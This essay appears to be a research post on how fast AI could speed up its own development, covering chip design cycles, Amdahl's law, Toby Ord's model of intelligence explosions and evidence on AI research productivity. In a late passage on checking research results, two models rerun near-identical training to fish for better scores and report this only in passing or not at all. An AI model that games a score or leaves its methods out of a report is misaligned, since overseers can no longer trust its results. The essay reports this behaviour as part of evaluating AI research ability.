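The commenter was right to ask Harris about staffing. Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports their estimate that research productivity falls by about 6.8% a year. At that rate, the same research effort produces about half as much progress after ten years.

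Chips may have improved steadily because companies kept adding people, with better computers playing a smaller part. This is the main rival to Harris's explanation, and it would also explain how design cycles stayed the same length while chips grew more complex.

But the two explanations can both be true. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, not by counting researchers, so money spent on computers and instruments counts as effort too. Their figure already includes whatever help researchers got from better computers. If that help was large, the underlying problems must have become harder even faster than the figure shows.

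Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* quotes an objection that the result shouldn't surprise anyone. Chip density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, and it seems natural that going from 32 million times the original density to 64 million times would take more people than the first doubling. On that count, each doubling has needed about 12% more researchers than the one before. This fits Phil Goetz's point about exponentially growing resources. An AI developer that could copy its researchers might increase their number eighteenfold much sooner than by hiring, but the copies would not speed up the factories.

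### Why checking takes so long

Engineers can't test everything a chip might do. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that a 128-bit chip would need 2^128 tests. At a billion tests a second, they would take about 10^22 years. Engineers therefore have to choose their tests well and keep testing until they are confident enough to pay for fabrication.

Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* surveyed 604 people working on chip projects and found that verification took up roughly half of project time and that most projects were behind schedule. SemiWiki reported from an earlier edition that the number of design engineers rose by 50% between 2014 and 2022, while the number of verification engineers rose by 144%. It also reported that projects by then had as many verification engineers as design engineers, and that the design engineers spent about half their time on verification.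 If so, verification took up about three-quarters of these engineers' time.

Even after all this checking, the first chips from the factory are rarely good enough to go into production. In *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, Harry Foster, chief scientist for verification at Siemens, wrote that only 5% of respondents on custom-chip projects reported success on the first attempt, down from 14.4% in 2024. Flaherty gives earlier figures of 32% in 2020 and 24% in 2022 in *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*. The survey's recruitment method changed in 2024, so the comparison between 2024 and 2026 is the safest. The numbers are still small, since 5% of the 320 respondents working on such chips is only sixteen people. Siemens also sells verification software, so it has a reason to stress the problem.

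Foster doesn't think the survey shows a single cause. Chips now contain more processors and depend more on software, and some failures appear only when parts that work separately are combined. For most of the past twenty years, according to Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study*, the rate of first-attempt success stayed fairly stable even as designs grew, which suggests that tools and methods were keeping up. When they fall behind, fabrication is delayed too, because engineers have to fix the design and send it back to the factory. Krishna and colleagues put the cost of a single tape-out at up to tens of millions of dollars.

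### Which steps AI has shortened

Google's AlphaChip does physical layout, learning by trial and error where to place the blocks of a circuit. In *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, Google DeepMind credited it with better-than-human layouts in three generations of Google's AI chips. In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Google's researchers said the company had used it for a larger share of the blocks in each generation.

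Other researchers disputed Google's claims. In 2023, *Communications of the ACM* reported that a leading specialist in design automation had found that the method did not perform as Google had described. Igor Markov, who worked at the chip design software company Synopsys, reviewed the evidence and concluded that AlphaChip did worse than human designers, commercial software and an older search method, and was slower too. Baxtel's *Google DeepMind refutes criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip* quotes his conclusion. Google's researchers answered that the critics had skipped the training on earlier designs and used far less computing power. *Nature*, which had published the original paper, later added a note disclosing that the study had used coordinates from commercial design software, according to *AlphaChip (controversy)* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

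Google's continued use of AlphaChip suggests that its engineers find it helpful, but doesn't show that it beats the alternatives. The time saved would be modest in any case. Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip* reports Google's claim that it saves thousands of hours of human effort on each generation of chips, but a team of two hundred people works about 400,000 hours a year.

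AlphaChip's developers Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, which has raised $335 million, to automate more of the chip design process. Elektroniktidningen's *AI ska ge snabbare chipdesign* describes a plan that starts after other people have finished the architecture, the logic and its verification. If the company succeeds, it will speed up layout and the final checks, but not logic verification, which is half of the work.

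Nvidia reports a larger time saving. When a chipmaker moves to a new manufacturing process, it has to redraw a library of 2,500 to 3,000 small standard circuits. William Dally, the company's chief scientist, said in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job* that eight engineers used to take about ten months to do this, and that an AI system now does it overnight on one processor. A reader objected that the comparison leaves out the time people spent building the system. That time matters a good deal if Harris was right about tools, though Nvidia can reuse the system for every new process. Dally still called verification the "really long pole", meaning the step that holds up the rest.

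Companies that sell design software have been trying to shorten that step. In the figures that Tom's Hardware collected, the gains are much smaller when the measurement covers more of the work. Cadence claimed that AI agents cut one loop of checking and fixing from five weeks to less than a day. Synopsys claimed to have roughly halved the time from a written specification to verified logic, a job that takes a team four to six months, with gains of up to fivefold in selected cases. Fujitsu, a Synopsys customer, reported that it had become 10% to 30% more productive at writing logic. These figures all come from the vendors or their customers, but the pattern is what one would expect if AI greatly speeds up some tasks and barely changes others.

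Agents can now design a small chip from start to finish. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna and colleagues gave their agent a 219-word description of a simple processor, and twelve hours later it had a finished layout. They compared the processor's performance to that of a low-end Intel chip from 2011. The agent sometimes made poor architectural choices and noticed only when the layout tools showed that the circuit was too slow. Krishna and colleagues therefore conclude that experienced architects will still have to guide such systems, but they predict that teams using them will finish even the most complex designs in three to six months.

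By November 2026, an agent in *ChipOmni* (2026) had designed a processor together with its memory and connections, and the layout passed the standard checks without human help. It contained about 224,000 standard circuit cells, far fewer than a leading-edge chip, which has billions of transistors. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a person set the goals and approved the work while agents wrote and improved a processor. They tested it on reprogrammable chips, which can take on a new design without being remanufactured. The agents' log lists 115 simulations and only four runs on a physical board.

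The start-up Architect Labs also used a reprogrammable chip. It gave its AI system a specification from two human architects and had an AI accelerator, Redwood, in less than two weeks. But Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* points out that nobody has manufactured Redwood as a dedicated chip, and that the company's efficiency figures for it are projections.

### Has the whole cycle become shorter?

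Across the industry, there is little sign of it yet. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8% of respondents said they used AI in verification beyond trials, but only 9% said it was broadly integrated into the work. Most projects in 2026 were behind schedule. An earlier Siemens survey found that the share of late projects had held at 67% between 2007 and 2012 despite growing complexity. Companies may be spending the time they save on more ambitious chips, much as they did with faster computers in Harris's day.

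The clearest exception is Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI designed to run its AI models. OpenAI says the project took nine months from initial design to tape-out. Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* reports that Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, compared this with the usual 18 months to two years. In that article, the nine months start with the first logic code, which came after the work on the architecture. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) date the start of design work to mid-2024 and count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives two to three years as the normal time from concept to tape-out, so by the 16-month count OpenAI saved between a third and a little over half of that time.

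It's hard to tell how much of this was due to AI, because OpenAI had a small and very skilled team and its partner Broadcom handled most of the physical design. Xataka's *Diseñar un chip de IA suele llevar años* reports that AI helped much more with the code than with the layout, where Broadcom and human engineers still did most of the work. Chris Leary, an engineer at OpenAI, said the models were better at whatever looked like software.

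By Shan and colleagues' count, tape-out was in late 2025. According to Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026), the first chips came back from the factory in May 2026, so OpenAI probably waited several months for them. AI then sped up the work again. In about 40 hours, OpenAI's models raised the speed of one important piece of software from 0.31% of the chip's theoretical maximum to almost 89%.

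OpenAI has since revised the chip, and the new version reportedly delivers up to 25% more performance for the same power. The next generation is due in 2028, with yearly updates after that, according to HotHardware. If AI helps design a better chip today, AI may therefore not run on that chip for about two years, although OpenAI could have chosen the 2028 date for business as well as technical reasons.

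## How long one round takes

OpenAI designed its Jalapeño chip unusually quickly, then probably waited several months for the factory to make it. If AI had done all the design work overnight, that wait would have been just as long. When steps follow one another, speeding one up can't save more time than that step originally took.

### Amdahl's law

This rule bears the name of the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, who presented it in 1967 as a limit on what a program gains from extra processors. As a formula, it is:

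S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time spent on the improved step, s is how many times faster that step becomes, and S is the speedup of the whole process. However large s gets, S never exceeds 1/(1 − f). *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, gives the example of a step that takes a fifth of the total time. Doing that step twenty times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of only 1.235, and doing it instantly would give 1.25.

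Suppose a round of tool-building takes ten days. People spend four days writing the tool, computers take three days to run it, and people then spend two days reviewing the results and one day deciding what to change.

| What changes | Writing | Running | Reviewing | Deciding | Whole round | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 days | 3 days | 2 days | 1 day | 10 days | None |
| AI writes 50 times faster | 0.08 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6.08 | 1.6 times |
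| AI does all three human steps 50 times faster | 0.08 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 3.14 | 3.2 times |
| Better tools also cut the run to 0.3 days | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.44 | About 23 times |

In the third row, computing time has replaced human speed as the main limit and accounts for more than 95% of the round. Making the AI even faster would save almost no time, because the round would still take three days even if the AI worked instantly.

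Handing the human steps to AI also changes how much a better tool speeds up the round. If the team had cut the run to 0.3 days while people were still doing everything else, the round would have taken 7.3 days, making it about 1.4 times faster. Once AI does the human steps, the same cut makes the round about seven times faster. The result of a perturbation test therefore depends on who is doing the rest of the work. Even if Yudkowsky was right that computers from 2018 would hardly have helped Intel's engineers in 2008, they might have helped a great deal if no people had been involved in the loop.

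The best guess in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is that if Anthropic's staff worked four times as fast, AI progress would be only about 1.75 times as fast. (Mythos is one of Anthropic's models.) If the steps in that progress happened strictly one after another, this would mean that staff work took up 57% of the time before the speedup, and that even doing it instantly would make progress only 2.3 times as fast.

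*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, prompted a similar argument. The forum post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* argued that this would take substantially longer. In a related exchange, *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, one participant allowed that an AI with superhuman judgment about which experiments to run could partly make up for slow coding and slow experiments, but he insisted that the whole process couldn't perform as well as its strongest part. The scenario's milestones can also be read as already allowing for such bottlenecks. Its "superhuman coder", for example, has to beat every research engineer at every engineering task, including whichever one would otherwise hold up the rest.

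That is a fair answer about human skills, but it doesn't shorten the three days of running. The point about judgment is harder to fit into Amdahl's formula, which assumes a fixed amount of work. A researcher who picks the right experiment first may need two rounds where a colleague needs six, even if each round takes as long as before.

The formula also assumes that the steps happen one after another, but *Between Spark and Silicon* warns that they overlap in real workflows. A team can write its next tool while the current one is running. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies Amdahl's formula to people working with AI agents, mentions another way around the limit, known as Gustafson's law. People can use the extra agents to do more work in the same time, rather than to finish the same work sooner. A laboratory might test a hundred ideas in a three-day run that used to test one. It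 would learn much more from each round, but it would still have to wait three days before building on the results.

### Bigger gains or shorter rounds

Whether it matters if a loop improves through bigger gains or through shorter rounds is the subject of a paper from August 2026. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, models self-improvement as a series of separate steps. Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, writes each step as:

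A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

A(n) is the AI system's capability after n rounds, and f gives the gain in the next round, which depends on the system's current capability. T(n) is the time that round n takes, which Ord calls the generation time. Each of his rounds is one full pass through the self-improvement loop, so it ends only when the improved system can start work on the next improvement, and it may include many smaller rounds of building and testing tools.

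Suppose every round takes a month and the gain is the square of current capability. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five months, more than three million. This is far faster than exponential growth, but capability is finite at every date. The corresponding smooth equation, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after exactly one month, because each tiny gain immediately speeds up further growth. In Ord's version, the gains made during a month have no effect on growth until the month is over.

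If every round takes at least a month, a loop can complete at most twelve in a year. Each round adds a finite amount, so the year's total is finite, however large the gains are. Capability could reach infinity by a certain date only if infinitely many rounds fitted in before it, so the rounds would have to keep getting shorter, with no lower limit on their length.

Ord's theorem gives the exact conditions. Capability reaches infinity in a finite time if, and only if:

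- all the generation times, T(1) + T(2) + T(3) and so on, add up to a finite total; and
- all the gains add up to infinity.

The total time can grow without limit even if each round is shorter than the last. If the rounds take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, the total passes ten years only after more than 12,000 rounds, but it would eventually pass a million years. If they take 1/2 a year, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total never exceeds one year. The condition on the gains is much easier to meet. A loop meets it if it adds the same amount every round, or even if its gains shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

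To show how sharp the division is, Ord compares two loops. In the first, round n takes 1/n of a year and multiplies capability A by 2^A. In the second, round n takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, which is only slightly less, and adds 1/n to capability. Only the second loop reaches infinite capability in a finite time.

Yet the first loop is far faster on any timescale people care about. If it starts at 1, its capability has 620 digits after four rounds, or about two years. The second loop takes more than thirteen years to complete a million rounds, and by then its capability has grown by only about 14. Its capability does go to infinity, but only after a century. Ord's theorem is about the shape of a curve in the very long run, so a curve with the less explosive shape can still be more dangerous.

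### Halving, with and without a floor

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published a simpler example in 1985. AI systems do the work of Yudkowsky's simulated engineers, and each doubling of computer speed again halves the time until the next. In Ord's retelling, the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years.

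Now suppose that everything else stays the same, but no round can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips. The three-month figure is invented.

| Doubling | Time taken, no floor | Finished by month | Time taken, three-month floor | Finished by month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 24 months | 24 | 24 months | 24 |
| 2nd | 12 | 36 | 12 | 36 |
| 3rd | 6 | 42 | 6 | 42 |
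| 4th | 3 | 45 | 3 | 45 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 46.5 | 3 | 48 |
| 6th | 0.75 | 47.25 | 3 | 51 |
| 7th | 0.375 | 47.6 | 3 | 54 |

The two loops accelerate identically for the first 45 months. At month 48, computer speed reaches infinity in the first loop, while the second has made computers 32 times as fast. The second loop then continues to double computer speed every three months. This is ordinary exponential growth, but at sixteenfold a year, compared with 1.4-fold a year at the start.

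Amdahl's law helps explain such a floor. Solomonoff's example assumes that researchers who work twice as fast finish the whole round in half the time. In the ten-day example, the three days of running might not speed up with them. If they don't, repeatedly doubling the speed of the other steps would give rounds of 10 days, 6.5, 4.75 and so on, approaching three days but never reaching it. Likewise, if a person has to approve every new system and always takes a day, a round can't be shorter than a day, however fast the machines are.

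Yudkowsky's continuous equation assumes that his engineers can use a faster chip as soon as they design it. If each new generation of chips took at least three months to arrive, the engineers' speed could still rise faster than any exponential, but it would never become infinite.

More recent forecasts often use continuous equations too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) models what would happen if AI took over all research on AI software. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and people who work at OpenAI and Anthropic. Software quality here means how much an AI system can do with a given amount of computing power or data. With central estimates from earlier research, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. After about a year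 and a half, progress is ten times as fast as today.

By the ninth doubling in Ord's model, quality doubles about every two weeks. Ord notes in the same paper that training a leading AI model can take three months or more. If every improvement required a training run that long, each new AI model would have to be about six doublings better than the last, or 64 times as good. Ord's model allows this. A short doubling time can therefore come from either frequent small gains or rare enormous ones, and someone who tracks only the doubling time can't tell which is happening.

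Chan and colleagues leave limits on computing power and data out of their model for simplicity, and they acknowledge that the model breaks down if extrapolated to infinity. They say that training runs are probably the most important of the slow steps, and that there is no direct evidence of how much such steps would slow progress. Developers can avoid some of the wait by improving an existing model after its main training, or by finding methods that reach the same capability with less training. It is unclear how far either approach can go.

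### Loops that take decades, months or seconds

Ord estimates that a round of AI helping to improve AI can take anywhere from seconds to decades, depending on what the AI is improving. Finding a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, is at the slow end. Finding a better way to pretrain a model, the long first stage of training on huge amounts of data, takes months, and finding a better scaffold may take seconds.

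Ord expects the fastest loops, such as a fixed model repeatedly redesigning its own scaffold, to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes, because they affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research. Progress would then have to wait for a slower loop to supply a better model or better chips, so the speed of the fastest loop shouldn't be taken as the speed of the whole process.

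For several years the pretraining loop was getting slower. The research group Epoch AI found that training time across 38 leading language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Developers were choosing longer runs to get more out of their chips, and this contributed about a third of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI expected the trend to stop around 2027, because a run of more than about nine months wastes money. A developer who starts later with better chips and algorithms can overtake one who started earlier.

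By this reasoning, the best length for a training run also depends on how fast chips and algorithms improve. Suppose a company wants the best model it can have by a certain date, and chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate of g a year. Starting later gives it better chips and algorithms but less time to use them, and the best run lasts 1/g years. Epoch AI estimated that each year algorithms improved threefold and chips gave 1.35 times as much computing for the same price. This makes g the natural logarithm of 3 × 1.35, or about 1.4, and the best run about 8.6 months long.

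If algorithms improve faster, the best length for a training run is shorter. Chan and colleagues' starting figure, a doubling of training efficiency every 4.5 months, is a little over sixfold a year and would shorten the best run to about five and a half months. At ten times that pace, it would be less than three weeks. The calculation is rough and assumes that better algorithms keep arriving whether or not anyone finishes a long run, which may not be true if the trained models are inventing them. Still, today's training runs are long partly because of the current pace of progress, so they are weak evidence that a round must always take months.

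Evaluation takes time as well as training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, one bottleneck in AI research is how long it takes to learn whether a change to an algorithm has made a model better. An AI can propose such a change in minutes, and the rest of the round is spent testing it.

### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short. If rounds have a minimum length and each one improves capability by the same percentage, he expects progress to go through several phases. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI does more of the work, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate rises, so progress is faster than exponential. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, now at machine speed. Eventually capability levels off as it approaches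 a limit.

In the example with the three-month floor, progress accelerates for the first 45 months and then enters the steady machine-speed phase. Harris guessed at much the same course in 2008, when he expected progress to speed up as computers took over and level off later. His human limit sets the pace of the first phase, and the second phase occurs as that limit disappears. The third phase depends on how much time computers and the physical world still need for each round, and on the gain from each round. If each round added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, progress in the machine-speed phase would follow a straight line.

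Ord doesn't estimate how fast the machine-speed phase would be. He told Rob Wiblin in an interview in July 2026 that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he stressed the "probably". He also doesn't find a floor on generation time reassuring. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* ends with a warning that AI could be dangerous even if it didn't change the shape of the curve and only made research ten times as fast. Society would then have a tenth of the time to respond to the same progress. The floor in the example above is not much more reassuring, because doublings would still come eight times as often as they did at the start.

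### What the model leaves open

Early measurements can't show which kind of growth is under way. The two loops in the table match exactly for almost four years and differ only after that. Ord describes a capability measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continued, capability would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date, even though the first few months look like the start of an explosion to infinity. He would count rising returns as some evidence for an explosion and falling returns as some evidence against one. He would also look at how much further the generation time could fall.

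The model also treats self-improvement as a single loop with a single generation time. An AI laboratory runs many loops at once, and it might revise a scaffold hundreds of times during a single training run. How much the fast loops add before the slow one finishes depends on the particular tools and models, so it can't be derived from the theorem.

It is also unclear what A should measure. Chess programs are rated on the Elo scale, where every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. If a program gains 100 points a year, its rating rises at a constant rate while its odds of winning grow exponentially, and nothing about the program makes either measure the right one. Whether capability reaches infinity depends less on this choice, because if the odds grow without limit, so does the rating.

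Other measures can go to infinity without anything very dramatic happening. A system that gets 99% of its tasks right fails about once in a hundred tasks, and one that gets 99.9% right about once in a thousand. At 100%, the time between failures is infinite, even if the system can do only simple tasks. Ord thinks the time horizon that METR reports, which is based on how long a task would take a person, is somewhat like this. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kind of tasks in the test, but the system might still lack creativity or be slow to learn anything new.

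Generation time is much easier to measure, because it requires only the dates when one system started work and when its successor took over. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI laboratories to report it, especially for pretraining and the later stage in which models learn from tasks whose answers a program can check.

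## The human steps: writing tools, reviewing them and choosing what to try

The ten-day example divided the human work into writing, reviewing and deciding, but its numbers were only illustrative. Evidence on how much time AI saves at each step is patchy, and some of it comes from companies that sell AI. Still, AI has clearly advanced further in writing than in reviewing or deciding.

### Writing

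Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. According to its *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines measures the quantity of code but not its quality.

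Anthropic also polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The company finds this plausible but expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

One of Anthropic's tests comes closer to measuring a round of tool-building. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

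These gains depend on how much room for improvement the original program leaves, so real training runs won't speed up fiftyfold. The comparison with a person is more informative. Claude can write, test and revise this piece of research software far better than a skilled human can in a working day, if someone has already built the checks and the timer.

Anthropic mentions in passing that its staff now use Claude to build exploratory tools that nobody would otherwise have built, which bears more directly on Harris's argument. Harris's colleague at Intel could diagnose mysterious manufacturing faults only because he had the skill and patience to program an electron microscope. If researchers can now get a working program by describing it, fewer questions should go unanswered for lack of someone who can program. Anthropic does not say how many of these tools its staff have built, and its main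 example of extra work is a repair job. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge guessed that a person would have needed four years.

According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI similarly reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt.

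Outsiders have measured much smaller effects. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial with sixteen experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

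The programmers in that trial used tools from early 2025, so its results no longer show how much current AI helps, but it is still good evidence of how wrong people can be about their own speed. They thought AI had cut their time to 0.8 times what it would have been, but their time had risen to 1.19 times, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made an error of the same size, their fourfold gain would really be about 2.7-fold. There is no particular reason to expect the same error from different people with much better tools, but even this correction would leave a large gain.

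METR, which ran the trial, began a larger one in August 2025. Ten programmers from the first trial took part again and finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, while 47 new recruits took 4% less time. Both estimates are consistent with no saving at all. METR (2026) also considers the data weak because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One programmer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty.

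The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI saves the most time, and METR thinks the true saving is probably larger than it measured. Some programmers also ran several agents at once and did other work while they waited, so they struggled to say how long each task had taken. For 2026 there is no trustworthy measurement of how much faster people write software with AI. But some programmers turn down paid work because they would have to do half of it without AI, so at least part of the benefit they see is probably real.

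### Teams that work on their own tools

Programmers can also use AI to improve the tools they use to work with AI. In *Hyperproductivity*, Steve Newman (2025), a co-founder of Google Docs, described several people who had made this their main activity. He wrote that instead of delivering a new piece of work each week, they delivered an improvement in how they worked.

One of them, Jesse Vincent, built a toolkit called Superpowers on top of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Much of it is "skills", or written instructions for jobs such as finding the cause of a bug. One of the first skills Vincent taught the agent was how to write new skills. When the agent writes one, it also makes up a task the skill should help with. It confirms that it can't do the task without the skill, then tries again using the skill.

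This is a whole round of building and testing a tool, and a person can contribute as little as a description of what the skill should do. The check is like a small perturbation test, because it supplies a better tool and changes nothing else. But it shows only that the new skill works. To find out whether the feedback loop is strong, Vincent would have to check whether each skill makes the next one quicker to write.

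A team at Microsoft used a similar toolkit, Amplifier, to improve Amplifier itself. Paul Payne, an engineer on the team, called the result "a type of exponential productivity". Such reports can't show whether the growth is exponential or a series of shrinking gains like those of the optimizing compiler. Newman listed the size of the productivity boost among the open questions.

He also gave reasons to expect limits. As far as he knew, all of these teams worked on small, new projects, and the largest project the Amplifier team had reported was Amplifier itself. They chose tasks that suited their tools, and they may already have been exceptional programmers. Engelbart's team was also exceptional, but in Hanson's view it lacked the many small insights of a large community. Vincent may be better placed, because the model he works with has learned from what such communities have written.

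Newman often heard people describe this way of working as exhausting. They have to keep several agents busy, stop them from interfering with one another and watch for new ways to save time. They can't settle into a routine, because they would automate any routine next. So even in teams that have handed nearly all the writing to agents, the pace still depends on how much a person can supervise.

### Reviewing

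As Anthropic produced more code, human review became a bottleneck, as Amdahl's law predicts when only one step gets faster. Review can also take longer than before, because there is more code to read. In the ten-day example, suppose AI cuts writing from four days to one but produces so much code that review takes four days instead of two. The round then takes nine days, so AI saves one day instead of the three it would have saved if review time hadn't changed.

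Some evidence from outside Anthropic points the same way. Faros, a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams, tracks 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, reports that by May 2026 individual developers in this data were still getting more done with AI, but review time and the number of bugs per developer had grown several times faster than those gains. These are a vendor's observations, and no experiment separates the effect of AI from other changes in those teams. A large percentage rise in review time also needn't cancel a smaller percentage gain in writing code if the team spent little time on review before.

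People don't have to do all of this work. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer based on Claude now reads proposed changes before they can go into the codebase. The company tested it on old code and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The people who wrote and checked the code had missed those bugs, so AI review can catch some that people don't. The test can't show whether it could replace human review, because it left out the bugs that people caught in time to prevent an incident.

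Claude's code also needs less correction than it used to. On the most open-ended programming tasks, Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier, though another copy of Claude judged success. Many of Anthropic's staff believe that Claude's code is now about as good as their own. If the code keeps improving, reviewers may be able to read less of it. For now, someone still has to find the sessions that failed, and an agent's own report may not help them do that.

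Research results can be harder to check than code, as David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI found in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). They asked two leading models to invent a new training method. Both models struggled to make progress, so they repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. The researchers had to check every result themselves, which used up some of the time the models were meant to save.

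### Choosing experiments when there is a score

AI researchers use the term research taste for skill at choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures part of this skill separately from programming skill. Each model gets a fixed problem in AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model, and describes an experiment in words. A coding agent, which is the same for every model, writes the code, runs it on one high-end Nvidia processor and reports the score. The model then decides what to try next and can continue until it has used 40 hours of processor time.

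Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt on each of the eight problems as their standard. They measured efficiency by the computing needed to reach a given score, so a model that took 10 hours to match an expert's 20-hour score would be twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for one by a human expert, including pay.

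Good choices therefore save computing time as well as human time, and a laboratory could gain from them without buying faster computers.

The experts were still better in some ways. The strongest of them first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. The models' final scores have also improved much more slowly than their efficiency, doubling about every 14.6 months.

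Jaffe and Sherburn found no components that were new to the literature in 540 of the models' submissions, and none in the human experts' submissions either. Of the experts' entries, 72% combined known components, 20% tuned a known recipe and 8% modified a known component. On problems of this size, people don't seem to need new components to do well.

Other results with a fixed score support the same conclusion. In April 2026, Anthropic had Claude agents study whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. The score was 0% if the stronger model did only as well as its supervisor and 100% if it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly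 to full-scale models.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner let agents propose training methods to reduce ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy, that public benchmarks already measure. The best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had a similar experience on a smaller scale. After he had spent months tuning the training of a small language model by hand, an agent working overnight found adjustments he had missed. He concluded that wherever an objective measure exists, the human limit is already unnecessary and researchers should let agents work without waiting for a human prompt at each step, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*. He also thought models were worse at anything "softer", and didn't expect their gains to carry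 over smoothly.

### Choosing when the score is missing or isn't enough

Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of that suspicion by hiding the score. In modified versions of four problems, they told the models roughly what to achieve but not how the result would be measured. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four problems, the drop isn't statistically significant. The experts also always had the score, so they might have slowed down just as much without it.

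In almost every run, the models built their own test to replace the missing one. Opus 5.0 often assembled it from public data that matched its guess about the hidden test. The older model usually set aside some of its training data, and the resulting scores often predicted its real performance badly.

In Owen and Bye's test, the models had a score to guide them but needed a better idea. Human researchers had recently published a method for post-training, the stage that follows pretraining, which Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen. Each model got 3,000 hours of processor time to invent something as good. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous count, but only 15% after a correction for how much it slowed training. Even this gain seems to have come from older methods that the model already had access to.

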